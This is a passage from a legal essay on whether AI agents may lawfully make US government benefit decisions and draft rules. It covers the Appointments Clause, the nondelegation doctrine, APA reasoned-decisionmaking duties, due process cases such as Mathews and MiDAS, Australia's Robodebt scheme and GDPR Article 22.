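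The second reading fits the purpose of the Clause better, because otherwise a department could avoid Senate confirmation by replacing its officers with software. But it goes further than the cases, which concerned people who already worked for the government. It would apply only where the authority is significant. Many government workers who process benefit claims are employees rather than officers, and an AI agent doing the same work under the same supervision would arguably need no appointment either. An agent that ran hearings and issued final rulings would be much closer to the judge in *Lucia*.

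### Case A with the agency's own model

Suppose the benefits agency runs the AI agent on its own computers. The agency's staff write the agent's instructions, and no company can change the system without their permission. The agent then ends payments without anyone's approval.

The private nondelegation doctrine probably does not apply here, since no private party exercises the power. If a company trained the underlying model, a claimant could argue that the training influences every decision, but the company does not know the claimant exists and cannot change the result in her case. The intelligible principle test should not be a problem either if the statute defines eligibility reasonably clearly.

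On the remaining issue, the Appointments Clause, the agency would again argue that the software is only the Secretary's instrument. If a court disagreed, the agency would want to show that an officer can reverse any termination. *Arthrex* suggests that the officer would not have to review all 10,000 files each month, as long as she could review any of them.

One weakness in the comparison is that the patent judges had at least been appointed, and *Arthrex* does not show that a power of review can legitimise a decision-maker whom nobody appointed. A claimant would cite *Lucia*, where the SEC's own review did not make the decision valid. But she would first have to persuade the court that ending one person's benefit is an exercise of significant authority, and the agency would respond that its human caseworkers do the same thing as employees rather than officers.

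### Case A with a vendor's service

Now suppose that a software company maintains the model and runs the AI agent on its own servers. Under the company's contract, the agent's output stops the payment automatically. A claimant can appeal to the agency afterwards.

The Appointments Clause probably matters less for an ordinary software company, which does not resemble the corporation in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the case whose test the Fifth Circuit applied to decide whether a corporation belongs to the government. That corporation was Amtrak. Congress had created it by a special law to serve government objectives, and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued more broadly in 2007 that the Clause covers anyone with significant and continuing government authority, including private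 individuals. The Fifth Circuit said that only the Supreme Court could adopt that view in place of *Lebron*. Gulf Coast Racing, one of the companies in the horseracing litigation, has asked the Supreme Court to apply the Clause to the Authority.

The private nondelegation doctrine, on the other hand, now applies directly, and the important fact is when the private party's work takes effect.

| Private party | What it does | When its work takes effect | Result |
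|---|---|---|---|
| Coal boards (1940) | Propose prices | After the commission approves | Upheld |
| Telephone fund company (2025) | Projects costs and revenues | After the FCC approves | Upheld |
| Horseracing Authority | Investigates and penalises | At once, unless an official suspends the penalty | Courts divided |
| Vendor in Case A, if officials approve each case | Recommends ending a payment | After an official approves | Probably lawful |
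| Vendor in Case A, if its AI agent decides alone | Ends the payment | At once, unless an appeal succeeds | Uncertain |

In the Fifth Circuit, it would be hard to defend letting a vendor's AI agent decide claims alone. The claimant loses her money before any official has seen her file, and if she doesn't appeal, no official ever will. Similarly, no official decides a horse owner's case if the owner settles.

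The benefits agency could make one argument that the FTC could not. Congress gave the Authority its enforcement powers by statute, whereas the agency created the vendor's role by contract and could change it to require prior approval without new legislation. But the Fifth Circuit also objected that real supervision had not happened in time, and a power the agency has not used would not answer that objection.

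The agency could not rely fully on the Sixth Circuit's decision either, because that court upheld the horseracing law against a facial challenge. A claimant who has already lost her payment can challenge the arrangement as the agency applied it to her, without proving that every possible use of the vendor is unlawful. The agency could still cite the Sixth Circuit's point that fresh review by officials can keep a private body subordinate. That argument would be stronger if the agency continued the payments until the appeal was over.

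Paying the vendor a flat fee would be safer than paying it a percentage of the money saved, which would let it profit from each termination. A claimant could compare a vendor paid by percentage to the coal producers who made rules for their competitors, although the comparison is imperfect because the vendor does not compete with her. In the horseracing case, the Fifth Circuit rejected a similar due process argument, mainly because the statute barred people with financial interests from the Authority's board and the challengers had not proved any actual conflict.

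So a claimant may have a constitutional argument against the vendor's service that she lacks against the agency's own system, even if both run the same model on the same file and make the same mistake. That argument gives her limited protection, because the agency can defeat it by having an official approve each termination, perhaps without much thought.

Many arrangements will fall between these two versions. For example, an agency may write its own instructions for a model that a company hosts and updates. A court would then need to know who can change the system's behaviour and who must approve a change first. Suppose the company installs an update, and the AI agent starts to give less weight to letters from claimants' doctors. If no official tested or approved the update, the company has in practice changed who keeps the benefit. An agency that wants to rely on *Consumers' Research* should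 at least require its own approval of each update.

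## What officials must do themselves when writing rules

An agency can lawfully hold a power, exercise it without delegating it, and still misuse it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is the main law on how federal agencies must make decisions. The debate about AI and the Act has mostly concerned rules, which bind everyone they cover. If the benefits agency in Case A ends one claimant's payment, one household suffers, but a rule about what counts as proof of illness could settle thousands of claims at once.

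### From proposal to court

The agency first publishes a proposal and invites the public to comment. The Act then requires "consideration of the relevant matter presented" before the agency issues a final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. These statements, which lawyers call preambles, are usually long. Tech Policy Press describes final rules that run to hundreds of pages and proposals that draw hundreds of thousands or even millions of comments. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and the court must set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". To repeal a rule, an agency must generally write a new one, and the process typically takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025).

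An AI agent could act at every stage.

| Step | What officials have traditionally done | What an AI agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Notice a danger, or a rule that no longer works | Search existing rules and list those to repeal |
| Drafting | Write the proposed text and the case for it | Produce both from a short instruction |
| Answering comments | Read the comments and reply to the significant ones | Sort, summarise and rebut them |
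| Giving reasons | Settle the final rule and explain the choice | Pick the outcome and write the explanation |

Agencies already use AI for parts of this work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposal, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify rules to rescind and draft the documents. Agencies had help sorting comments before AI. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Coglianese recalls contractors who photocopied the comments, cut them up and filed the pieces by subject.

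### The DOGE plan

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a leaked slide deck from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led. The deck described an AI tool to review more than 200,000 federal rules. The tool had identified 100,000 that could be removed, and agencies had until September 1 to finish their own lists, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. DOGE argued that these rules could be removed because no statute required them, as Aida explains in *Ticking the Boxes*. It wanted them removed by January 2026.

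The plan left little time for human review. Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that a human would have had 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. At that speed, 100,000 comments would take less than 17 minutes. Dooling reports in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that lawyers would have spent 30 minutes on each proposed rule and each final rule, and that the whole effort would have needed 7% of the usual human work.

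Government records show how DOGE presented such a tool, SweetREX, to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that the AI would mark each rule "keep, delete, or partial delete", attorneys would review the suggestions and staff would make the final decision. Formally, the AI would only recommend, but the instructions made elimination "the default case". An official who disagreed had to enter a reason in a spreadsheet, and the AI's suggestion would stand if the official did nothing.

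DOGE also estimated in the slides that SweetREX would cut the time needed to review 100,000 comments from 36 hours to 2.4. The 36-hour figure for human review allows about 1.3 seconds per comment, which is too little time to read one. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the job often took weeks.

The promised repeals did not arrive on schedule. In February 2026, Ascher and Lewis wrote that the large number expected had yet to reach the White House office that reviews new rules. DOGE had disbanded by then, but its software still seems to be in use. The Office of Management and Budget has rolled out a "SweetREX Regulation AI Plan Builder", according to Democracy Forward, a legal group that is suing for records. It is unclear whether HUD has repealed anything based on SweetREX's output. A source who knew the records told FedScoop that reading the Federal Register, where agencies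 publish their rules, would not be enough to tell.

### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025, more than 100 Transportation Department employees watched a demonstration of rule-writing with Gemini, Google's language model. Staff told ProPublica that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the writing and dismissed most of what goes into a preamble as "word salad". He typed in a few keywords, and Gemini produced something that resembled a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text. At a meeting the next month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough," according to the meeting notes. He also said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

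The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, one staffer told ProPublica. It is unclear whether the department published that rule. In May, Skerry (2026) wrote in *Don’t Believe the Hype* that nobody yet knew whether a rule drafted by Gemini would survive a court challenge. By August 2026, the department's AI plans described a more modest use than drafting rules, an agentic system that categorises comments and detects their tone.

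### The airbag case

A court would start with the duty of reasoned decisionmaking, which requires an agency to consider the relevant evidence and explain its choice. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the Transportation Department's road safety agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers had planned to fit mostly belts that people could easily unhook, so the agency doubted the rule would do much good. The Supreme Court held the repeal arbitrary, mainly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

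The Court said an agency fails if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely overlooks an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be attributed to expertise. Ascher and Lewis link these failures to known faults of language models, which invent facts, tend to agree with whatever the user assumes, and can lose track of information in a very long record.

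DOGE's plan fits *State Farm* badly even if the software makes no mistakes. An agency is free to repeal a rule that no statute requires, but the lack of a requirement is not a reason to repeal it. The agency would still have to weigh what the rule achieves and consider obvious alternatives, such as a narrower version. The HUD instructions also required officials to justify keeping a rule, whereas a court would require the agency to justify removing it.

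The Transportation Department's plan is easier to defend, because careful staff could add whatever Gemini left out of the first draft. But the department would be unwise to treat the preamble as filler, since courts look there for the agency's reasons.

### Must a person do the thinking?

*State Farm* governs what the explanation must contain. Scholars disagree about whether people at the agency must also have done the thinking behind it. Most of the debate took place in a *Yale Journal on Regulation* symposium in early 2026.

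Ascher and Lewis argue that the Administrative Procedure Act can plausibly be read to require officials to reason through a rule themselves. An agency may act only after "consideration" of the comments, and the Supreme Court expects it to "examine the relevant data". On their reading, Congress assumed that officials would do this thinking, so an agency that approves an AI's choice after 12 minutes has abdicated its duty. They also cite the D.C. Circuit's warning that an official who depends on "severely skewed staff summaries" may fail to consider the comments. An AI's summary could be skewed in the same way.

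A more modest claim is easier to defend, namely that an agency relying on a language model should explain why it chose that model, how it instructed it and how it checked the results. The claim rests on an analogy with mathematical models, where courts already make agencies explain their assumptions and defend them when someone objects. This duty would stop an agency from adopting the output blindly, but it would not oblige anyone to do the work without AI. It may be hard to fulfil. A June 2026 post in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that federal purchasing rules are a major obstacle to finding out how a vendor trained its model.

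Their argument about prejudgment is weaker, as they partly concede. A court can disqualify an official for having an "unalterably closed mind", but they know of no challenger who has proved that an official had one, and the Supreme Court has refused to read a general test of open-mindedness into the Act. They reply that AI might change the analysis, because a prompt can rule out every answer but one in advance.

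Aida gives the example of a HUD manager who tells an employee to rebut every critical comment. The employee may develop doubts while writing, but an AI system given the same instruction is much less likely to push back. It also describes a hypothetical case in which HUD uses AI to draft a proposal, analyse the comments and write the final notice, while a person looks over each document. The public might receive fuller replies than usual, although nobody at HUD had read even the best comment in full.

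She argues from the Act's purpose that its procedures improve rules only when people carry them out, but she does not call for a ban. If AI becomes better than people at predicting things like which drugs are too dangerous to sell, she would adapt the procedures, perhaps by having computer scientists review the code.

Dooling takes the strictest position, that officials who owe the public reasons must write those reasons themselves, because writing is how people discover that an argument doesn't work. Judges, for example, sometimes start an opinion and find that it won't come out as planned. Dooling thinks editing an AI's draft is not enough, since a busy editor tends to accept the draft's framing. A cabinet secretary may still leave the drafting to staff, because a rule is the work of the whole agency, but not to an AI system, which Dooling considers outside the agency.

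That resembles the line between subordinates and outsiders in *U.S. Telecom*, and software that an agency runs itself is again hard to classify as either. Courts will probably be less strict than Dooling's rule, because *State Farm* requires the agency to give a satisfactory explanation regardless of who wrote the first draft. Her point about framing matters more. An official who begins with a finished draft is less likely to think of an option it omits, and the road safety agency lost in 1983 because it had overlooked an option.

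### Judging the rule on its face

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, agree that the Act assumes a human decision-maker but doubt that this will matter much in court. If the agency bases the rule on evidence, answers the significant comments and explains its reasoning coherently, they expect judges not to question how the rule was drafted, "perhaps absent some external reason to suspect overreliance on AI". If the agency does not, the rule will fail whether a person or an AI wrote it. They also think rulemaking already fell well short of the ideal of open deliberation before AI, because agencies do most of the work before they invite comments and often hire contractors to read and summarise the responses.

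A judge who already distrusts an agency's rule may decide against it on learning that AI wrote the justification. One recommendation is to have the AI set out several possible standards, for instance three, with the advantages of each, and let officials choose. An agency that adopts the only standard the AI proposed may be unable to show that it considered any alternatives.

In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese also focuses on the result but demands more proof of its quality. He found that ChatGPT would readily recommend cutting the national limit for ozone in the air from 70 parts per billion to 60. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not lawfully adopt that figure just because ChatGPT recommended it. She would need a record showing that officials had reviewed the health evidence and compared several limits, including the present one.

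His general test is whether an agency can validate the tool. If a tool performs the same narrow task thousands of times, the agency can compare its answers with known outcomes or with human decisions. If the tool proves better than people, he thinks deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary. But there is basically one national standard for each pollutant, so a tool that sets these standards would have no track record to check, and officials must still do the policy analysis themselves.

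His criticism applies best to a chatbot that only offers an opinion. Much of it would not apply to an AI agent that collected the health studies, modelled each limit and compared the consequences, but officials would then have to check the analysis. Skerry believes that proper checking, including a search for what the AI left out, would take longer than having experts build the record themselves. That could well be true of an ozone standard, but it is much less likely for a rule that corrects an outdated cross-reference.

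### "Rather than the computer"

Writers on both sides of this debate cite *Sierra Club v. Costle*, a 1981 D.C. Circuit decision. The EPA had set limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants, using a computer model to forecast how electricity companies would respond. The court upheld the limits and accepted that such models were useful, but the agency had to disclose its data and assumptions, take comments on them and admit uncertainty. Final responsibility for policy also had to stay "with the agency rather than the computer".

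Ascher and Lewis think that phrase reflects a requirement of substantive human involvement. Coglianese thinks an agency can satisfy it by validating the tool and its use. The case doesn't settle the disagreement, because EPA officials had used the forecasts to compare several possible limits and had then chosen one. The court never had to consider an official who lets the computer choose the limit and adopts it without reading it. Such an official would be responsible in the sense that she must answer for the rule, but it is harder to say that she made the decision.

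Another part of the opinion supports Jones and Ünel. Environmentalists complained that the EPA had held meetings after the comment period, including one with President Carter, without putting them all on the record. The court recognized that unrecorded pressure from a president might change an outcome, but it refused to require a record of the President's meeting because the public record had to support the final rule anyway. A court that tolerates hidden influence from the White House might well tolerate it from a language model, although a president is answerable to voters.

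Crews, in *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI*, expects today's judges to add few safeguards. Many of the procedural duties agencies follow come from appeals court rulings of the 1960s and 1970s rather than the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges to stop inventing procedures. The *Portland Cement* doctrine of 1973 survived, and it requires an agency to disclose the important factual material it relied on. Crews thinks this could plausibly cover an AI-written equivalent of a staff report, but that extending it to prompts would be new. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote, when he was an appeals judge, that the doctrine is inconsistent with the Act's text, so a challenger who presses for the prompts might lead courts to abandon the doctrine altogether.

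Crews would have courts wait for agencies to develop customs and then enforce them, as courts did with the 30-day minimum for comment periods. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* raises the questions of what happens in the meantime and what happens if the customs turn out to be bad.

His warning affects some of the proposed duties more than others. The text gives no obvious basis for a duty to write without AI or to keep an open mind, but it does include the phrase "consideration of the relevant matter presented". A textualist could hold that nobody has considered a comment if only software has processed it, or that the Act gives the duty to "the agency" and lets it choose its methods. The first reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "consideration", but the second is closer to how agencies have long handled comments in bulk.

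### Why AI use is hard to prove

Officials' duty to think about a rule is of little use to a challenger who cannot show that they failed to do so. Courts normally judge a rule on the administrative record, the material on which the agency based its decision. The agency compiles this record and usually leaves out internal drafts and staff discussions. Chatbot prompts are similar to internal drafts, so they may be left out too. Judges also presume that officials have done their jobs properly, and the 1941 *Morgan* ruling protects officials from most questions about their thinking. Aida adds that AI-written text may be mistaken for unusually careful human work.

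The exception for bad faith may not help challengers much. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census as "contrived", after evidence from outside the original record came to light. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI, because the explanation a model gives may not be how it reached its answer. But an official who sincerely believes the model's explanation is not hiding anything, so a court might not find the bad faith needed to order her files disclosed. A challenger also needs some evidence of bad faith before a court will order the agency to produce more evidence.

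That first evidence must come from elsewhere. The Transportation Department's plan became public through staff and leaked notes, and the prompts behind a mass cancellation of humanities grants emerged in a lawsuit. Requests under the Freedom of Information Act are slower. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* reports dozens of requests to more than fifteen agencies, most still without a meaningful response. Student Defense (2026), a legal group for students, sued the Education Department in June after waiting about three months for records on AI in the department's rulemaking, well past the statutory deadline of 20 business days.

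Ascher suggests an easier method, filing a comment that asks whether the agency used AI and argues that the law requires an answer. He doubts that the Act makes agencies disclose every use of AI, but they probably have to respond to the argument. Readers can find some mistakes without inside information, such as a preamble that cites a study that doesn't exist.

### A new rule at the benefits agency

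Suppose the agency in Case A wants a rule under which claimants with certain illnesses count as fit for work after 12 months unless they send new medical evidence. Its AI agent proposes the rule, drafts the preamble and summarises 40,000 comments. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 3,300 hours. Many will be copies of the same letter, so it makes sense to let the agent group those.

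The officials would be wise to read the detailed submissions themselves, such as those from doctors' associations, and to compare a sample of the rest with the AI agent's summary. They should also consider alternatives, such as a 24-month period or an exemption for incurable illnesses, before settling on this rule, and record why they rejected them. The agency should put the model, its instructions and the results of those checks into the record, where a court can see them.

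If the Secretary's staff skip all this and sign, a claimant may never be able to prove it. She has a better chance of challenging the rule if the rule itself is defective. Suppose the doctors warned in a comment that some of the listed illnesses come and go, so a patient can be well in the twelfth month and bedridden in the fourteenth. If the final rule ignores that warning, a court can set the rule aside without finding out whether a person or an AI agent missed the comment.

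## Decisions about individuals: hearings and laws on automated decisions

The Due Process Clauses of the US Constitution forbid the federal and state governments to take life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. A benefit that a statute promises to everyone who qualifies counts as property, so a claimant who loses such a benefit must have a chance to show that the agency is wrong about her. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, due process is only the minimum. Agencies may offer more, but judges cannot demand procedures that neither the Constitution nor a statute requires.

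### The three factors

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a welfare recipient must have a hearing before her payments stop. The hearing can be less formal than a trial, but she must receive notice with reasons and be allowed to present her case orally to the decision-maker and confront witnesses against her. The decision-maker must be impartial, give reasons and identify the evidence behind them.

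The Court required much less for disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them for nearly four years when, in 1972, a state agency wrote to tell him that he no longer seemed disabled. It had his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. He replied that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability, but his payments stopped anyway. He could have had a hearing afterwards, though the whole process would have taken more than a year. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court held that this procedure was fair enough and told judges to weigh three factors:

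1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and work that extra safeguards would involve.

On the first factor, the Court noted that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so a worker who loses them may have savings or qualify for welfare. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed. On the second, the Court thought that medical reports are easier to judge on paper than the honesty of a witness. The parties disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. The reversal rate was 3.3% for all its decisions and 58.6% for those taken to a hearing.

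In Case A, the procedure owed to claimants depends first on the type of benefit. If the payments go only to people too poor to live without them, *Goldberg* entitles each claimant to a hearing before payments stop, whether a caseworker or an AI agent handles the file. If they resemble Eldridge's, an exchange of letters may be enough. But the U.S. Supreme Court relied on Eldridge having received a summary of the evidence, access to his file and time to reply before the money stopped. An AI agent that ends payments before notifying claimants would probably violate due process under either ruling.

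AI affects the second factor most. Suppose the AI agent wrongly ends 3% of the payments, or 300 a month. Officials would need about 1,670 hours to read all 10,000 files, and if they caught half of the mistakes, they would spend about 11 hours for each one they caught. A court could easily find that worthwhile. If the error rate were 0.3%, they would spend about 111 hours for each mistake caught, and the argument for reading every file would be much weaker. An agency cannot make this calculation unless it has measured its error rate.

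An AI agent that is right about most illnesses but usually wrong about one might also pass the test, because the Court looks at "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A claimant with that illness would do better to argue that the agent misreads the statute or ignores her evidence.

### Does due process require a human decision-maker?

When Pasquale, a law professor, wrote *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), he found no top court that had decided whether due process includes a right to a human decision-maker. He argues that it does in all but trivial or routine cases. He reasons that courts developed the doctrine for disputes between humans and may have taken a human decision-maker for granted.

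Coglianese takes nearly the opposite view in a 2020 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. He argues that the claimant's interest in her money is the same whoever decides, so only the other two *Mathews* factors change. If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes and costs less, both favour using it. He suggests that due process might eventually require agencies to use algorithms, and that people may need a say in how an agency designs the system, perhaps through public comments and hearings.

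Coglianese is right that none of the three factors in *Mathews* concerns who decides. But the case helps an agency less than it seems to. In the procedure that the Court upheld, a physician and a trained assessor made the first decision and a federal examiner then reviewed it, so the Court had no reason to consider what would happen if nobody read the file.

*Goldberg* is even harder to reconcile with an AI agent deciding alone. A claimant could perhaps make an oral case to software, but if the main evidence against her is a score, she has no witness to question. Pasquale quotes Coglianese and Lehr conceding that the only meaningful way to find errors would probably be a proceeding that fully explores the algorithm and its data. Few benefits claimants could afford the expert this would require.

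The duty to give reasons is therefore likely to matter more in practice than an abstract right to a human. A claimant who is told only "your score was 84" has nothing to answer. Coglianese would again let an agency rely on validation, along with a general account of how its algorithm works. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, points out that under this approach an expert may be able to show that people with certain attributes generally warrant certain treatment, but not that this particular person deserves it. His example is a program that predicts someone's taste in shoes from the fruit she buys for breakfast. The program might predict well, but a benefits agency could hardly give a claimant that kind of reason for its decision.

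Garrett, a law professor at Duke, argues that governments should use only models that disclose which factors they considered and how much weight each one had. In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), he says that a "black box" gives no notice at all and that interpretable models perform just as well. That is plausible for a score based on twenty facts about a claimant. An agency would probably find his standard much harder to meet with an AI agent built on a language model, because the agent's explanations may not match how it reached its answer.

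Courts have not gone as far as Garrett would like. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a risk score at sentencing even though the vendor kept its formula secret, because the defendant could check the personal information used to calculate the score. In *United States*, a chapter in an international survey of automated government decisions, Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026) cite the case to show how hard it is to win a due process claim. But the court also held that the score could not be the determinative factor in a sentence, so *Loomis* is a poor precedent for letting an AI agent decide alone.

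Present law probably allows an AI agent to make the first decision if the claimant receives notice and specific reasons, can reply before she loses the money, and can take her case to a person with the power to reverse it. Nevada's unemployment agency has planned a system that puts the last of these conditions in doubt. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a process in which AI reads the transcript of an appeal hearing and the documents, then recommends a ruling, which a human referee signs or revises. The agency hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee could read only a very small file in that time, so in larger cases she would be relying on the AI's account of the evidence.

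An agency can avoid most of these problems by automating only the decisions that help people, because people are unlikely to sue over a payment they wanted. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman report that the Social Security Administration uses a program to find disability claims that are very likely to succeed, and that since 2010 it has let human examiners grant some of them without a medical expert. The agency in Case A could similarly let its AI agent continue the payments that are clearly due and send every proposed termination to a caseworker.

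### Michigan: fraud findings without a human

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used software to determine whether people had committed unemployment fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, relied on logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions with a set result for each answer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the program flagged a discrepancy in someone's records, sent a questionnaire, used the logic tree to determine whether there had been fraud, and then collected the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages.

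Many of the discrepancies came from the program's own calculations. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that MiDAS averaged a person's income instead of looking at individual paychecks. For example, a worker might earn $6,500 in the first month of a quarter and then lose her job. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, that is $500 a week. If she truthfully reported no income for the weeks after that, the program would treat her as having hidden $500 in each of them.

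She then had ten days to respond to the questionnaire. It was multiple-choice and did not include the agency's reasons for suspecting her. Some answers automatically led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to reply. The program sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended, without following up by post or phone.

MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of fraud in two years and demanded repayment with penalties of 400%, writes Gilman, a law professor, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Someone who had received $2,000 would owe $10,000. More than a thousand people declared bankruptcy. The state's auditor reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93% did not involve fraud. A procedure with that error rate would be hard to defend, though the rate may be different for the accusations the auditor did not review.

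Despite the error rate, the legal results were mixed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true. It held that they had a clearly established right to a hearing before they lost their benefits and tax refunds. The court later said that the fact that a computer had made the decision "did not alter the inquiry".

By 2023 only four claimants were left in the case, and the evidence about them was different. None had lost a current payment, because MiDAS had accused them after their benefits ended. They had received notices with 30 days to protest, and the state took no money until months or years later. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the court ruled for the two remaining supervisors because officials are personally liable for damages only if they violate a clearly established right, and no earlier case had condemned notices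 like these. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

Other claimants did better under Michigan's constitution. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can recover damages from the state for due process violations if no other adequate remedy exists. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that the vote was 4–3 and that about 40,000 workers could now sue. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which lists legal challenges to government algorithms, gives the eventual outcome as $20 million.

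The judges were concerned that Michigan had punished people without a fair chance to answer, which a clerk following the same logic tree would also have done. No court held that using a computer was in itself unconstitutional. Automation still did more than add speed, because a clerk who had to accuse dozens of people a day because they hadn't answered a form might have asked whether they had received it. The US Department of Labor has since told states not to let such systems make determinations without human review, though as a condition of a federal programme rather than an interpretation of the Due Process Clause.

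Idaho and Arkansas also lost cases over formulas that cut disabled people's care. A federal court found Idaho's tool for setting Medicaid budgets too unreliable to satisfy due process, and Arkansas had introduced its formula without proper public notice. These agencies also could have kept using formulas if they had tested them, explained them and adopted them correctly.

### Australia: the Robodebt scheme

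Australia's Robodebt scheme used averages in much the same way as MiDAS but affected about ten times as many people. From 2016, the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match, it asked people to explain the difference, sometimes years after they had thrown away their payslips. If they could not explain it or did not reply, the system divided their yearly income by 26, assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight, and calculated a debt.

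This works only for someone with a steady wage. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. Her yearly income was A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. The system would calculate A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight in which she claimed, although she had reported her income correctly.

The government claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. It had acknowledged in early 2017 that about one in five people who received its letters owed nothing. That figure understates the failure because a debt based only on an average had no legal basis, whether or not the person had earned too much.

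The scheme failed in court without a contested judgment. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had no evidence that could show Deanna Amato, a former student, owed the money it had demanded. It later agreed to refund or cancel the debts of everyone in her position and to pay A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

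The main fault here was an unlawful rule. Parliament had made benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. Officials had sometimes used averages by hand before 2016, and basing a debt on them alone would have been wrong then too. The new system let the government make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, and it dropped much of the work staff used to do, such as asking employers for payroll records. It also left recipients to disprove their debts, although the burden of proof should have been on the government.

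In Case A, a court may therefore never reach the question of whether an AI agent can make the decision. If the agent is instructed to treat a missed appointment as proof of recovery, but the statute does not count it as proof, every termination on that ground is unlawful. Having a human sign each letter would not correct the error unless she knew the law well enough to notice it.

### The EU's restriction on automated decisions

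In the American and Australian disputes, judges applied general principles to software. Some legislatures have instead written rules for solely automated decisions, which are decisions made about a person without meaningful human involvement.

| Law | When may software decide alone? | What may the person demand? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 22 of the GDPR | If a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | Usually human intervention, a chance to give her view and a way to contest the decision |
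| Britain: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Generally, with tighter limits for sensitive data | Information, a chance to give her view, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| Germany: section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act | If a legal provision authorises it and the decision involves no discretion | Attention to relevant facts that the program would miss |
| Australia: various statutes | If a statute lets the agency use a computer program | The usual rights of review and appeal |

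The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ending a benefit clearly has such an effect. The right has three exceptions, and a benefits agency would normally need the one that applies when a law authorises the automated decision and protects the claimant's rights. Consent is another exception, but it would rarely help the agency because a person who needs the money is hardly free to refuse.

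An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get the score explained, because SCHUFA would not be obliged to explain it and the lender could not.

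A claimant in Case A could use this reasoning against a vendor whose AI agent only recommends terminations, because a recommendation that caseworkers almost always follow may already be the decision. American constitutional law leads to nearly the opposite result, since under *Consumers' Research* even an easily given approval counts. But the EU judges did not define "strongly". A caseworker who rejects one recommendation in ten has arguably made up her own mind about the other nine, or she may only be catching the obvious errors.

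The same court strengthened the right to reasons in February 2025. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit check, and the court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her personal data. A formula alone would not be enough, because most people could not understand it.

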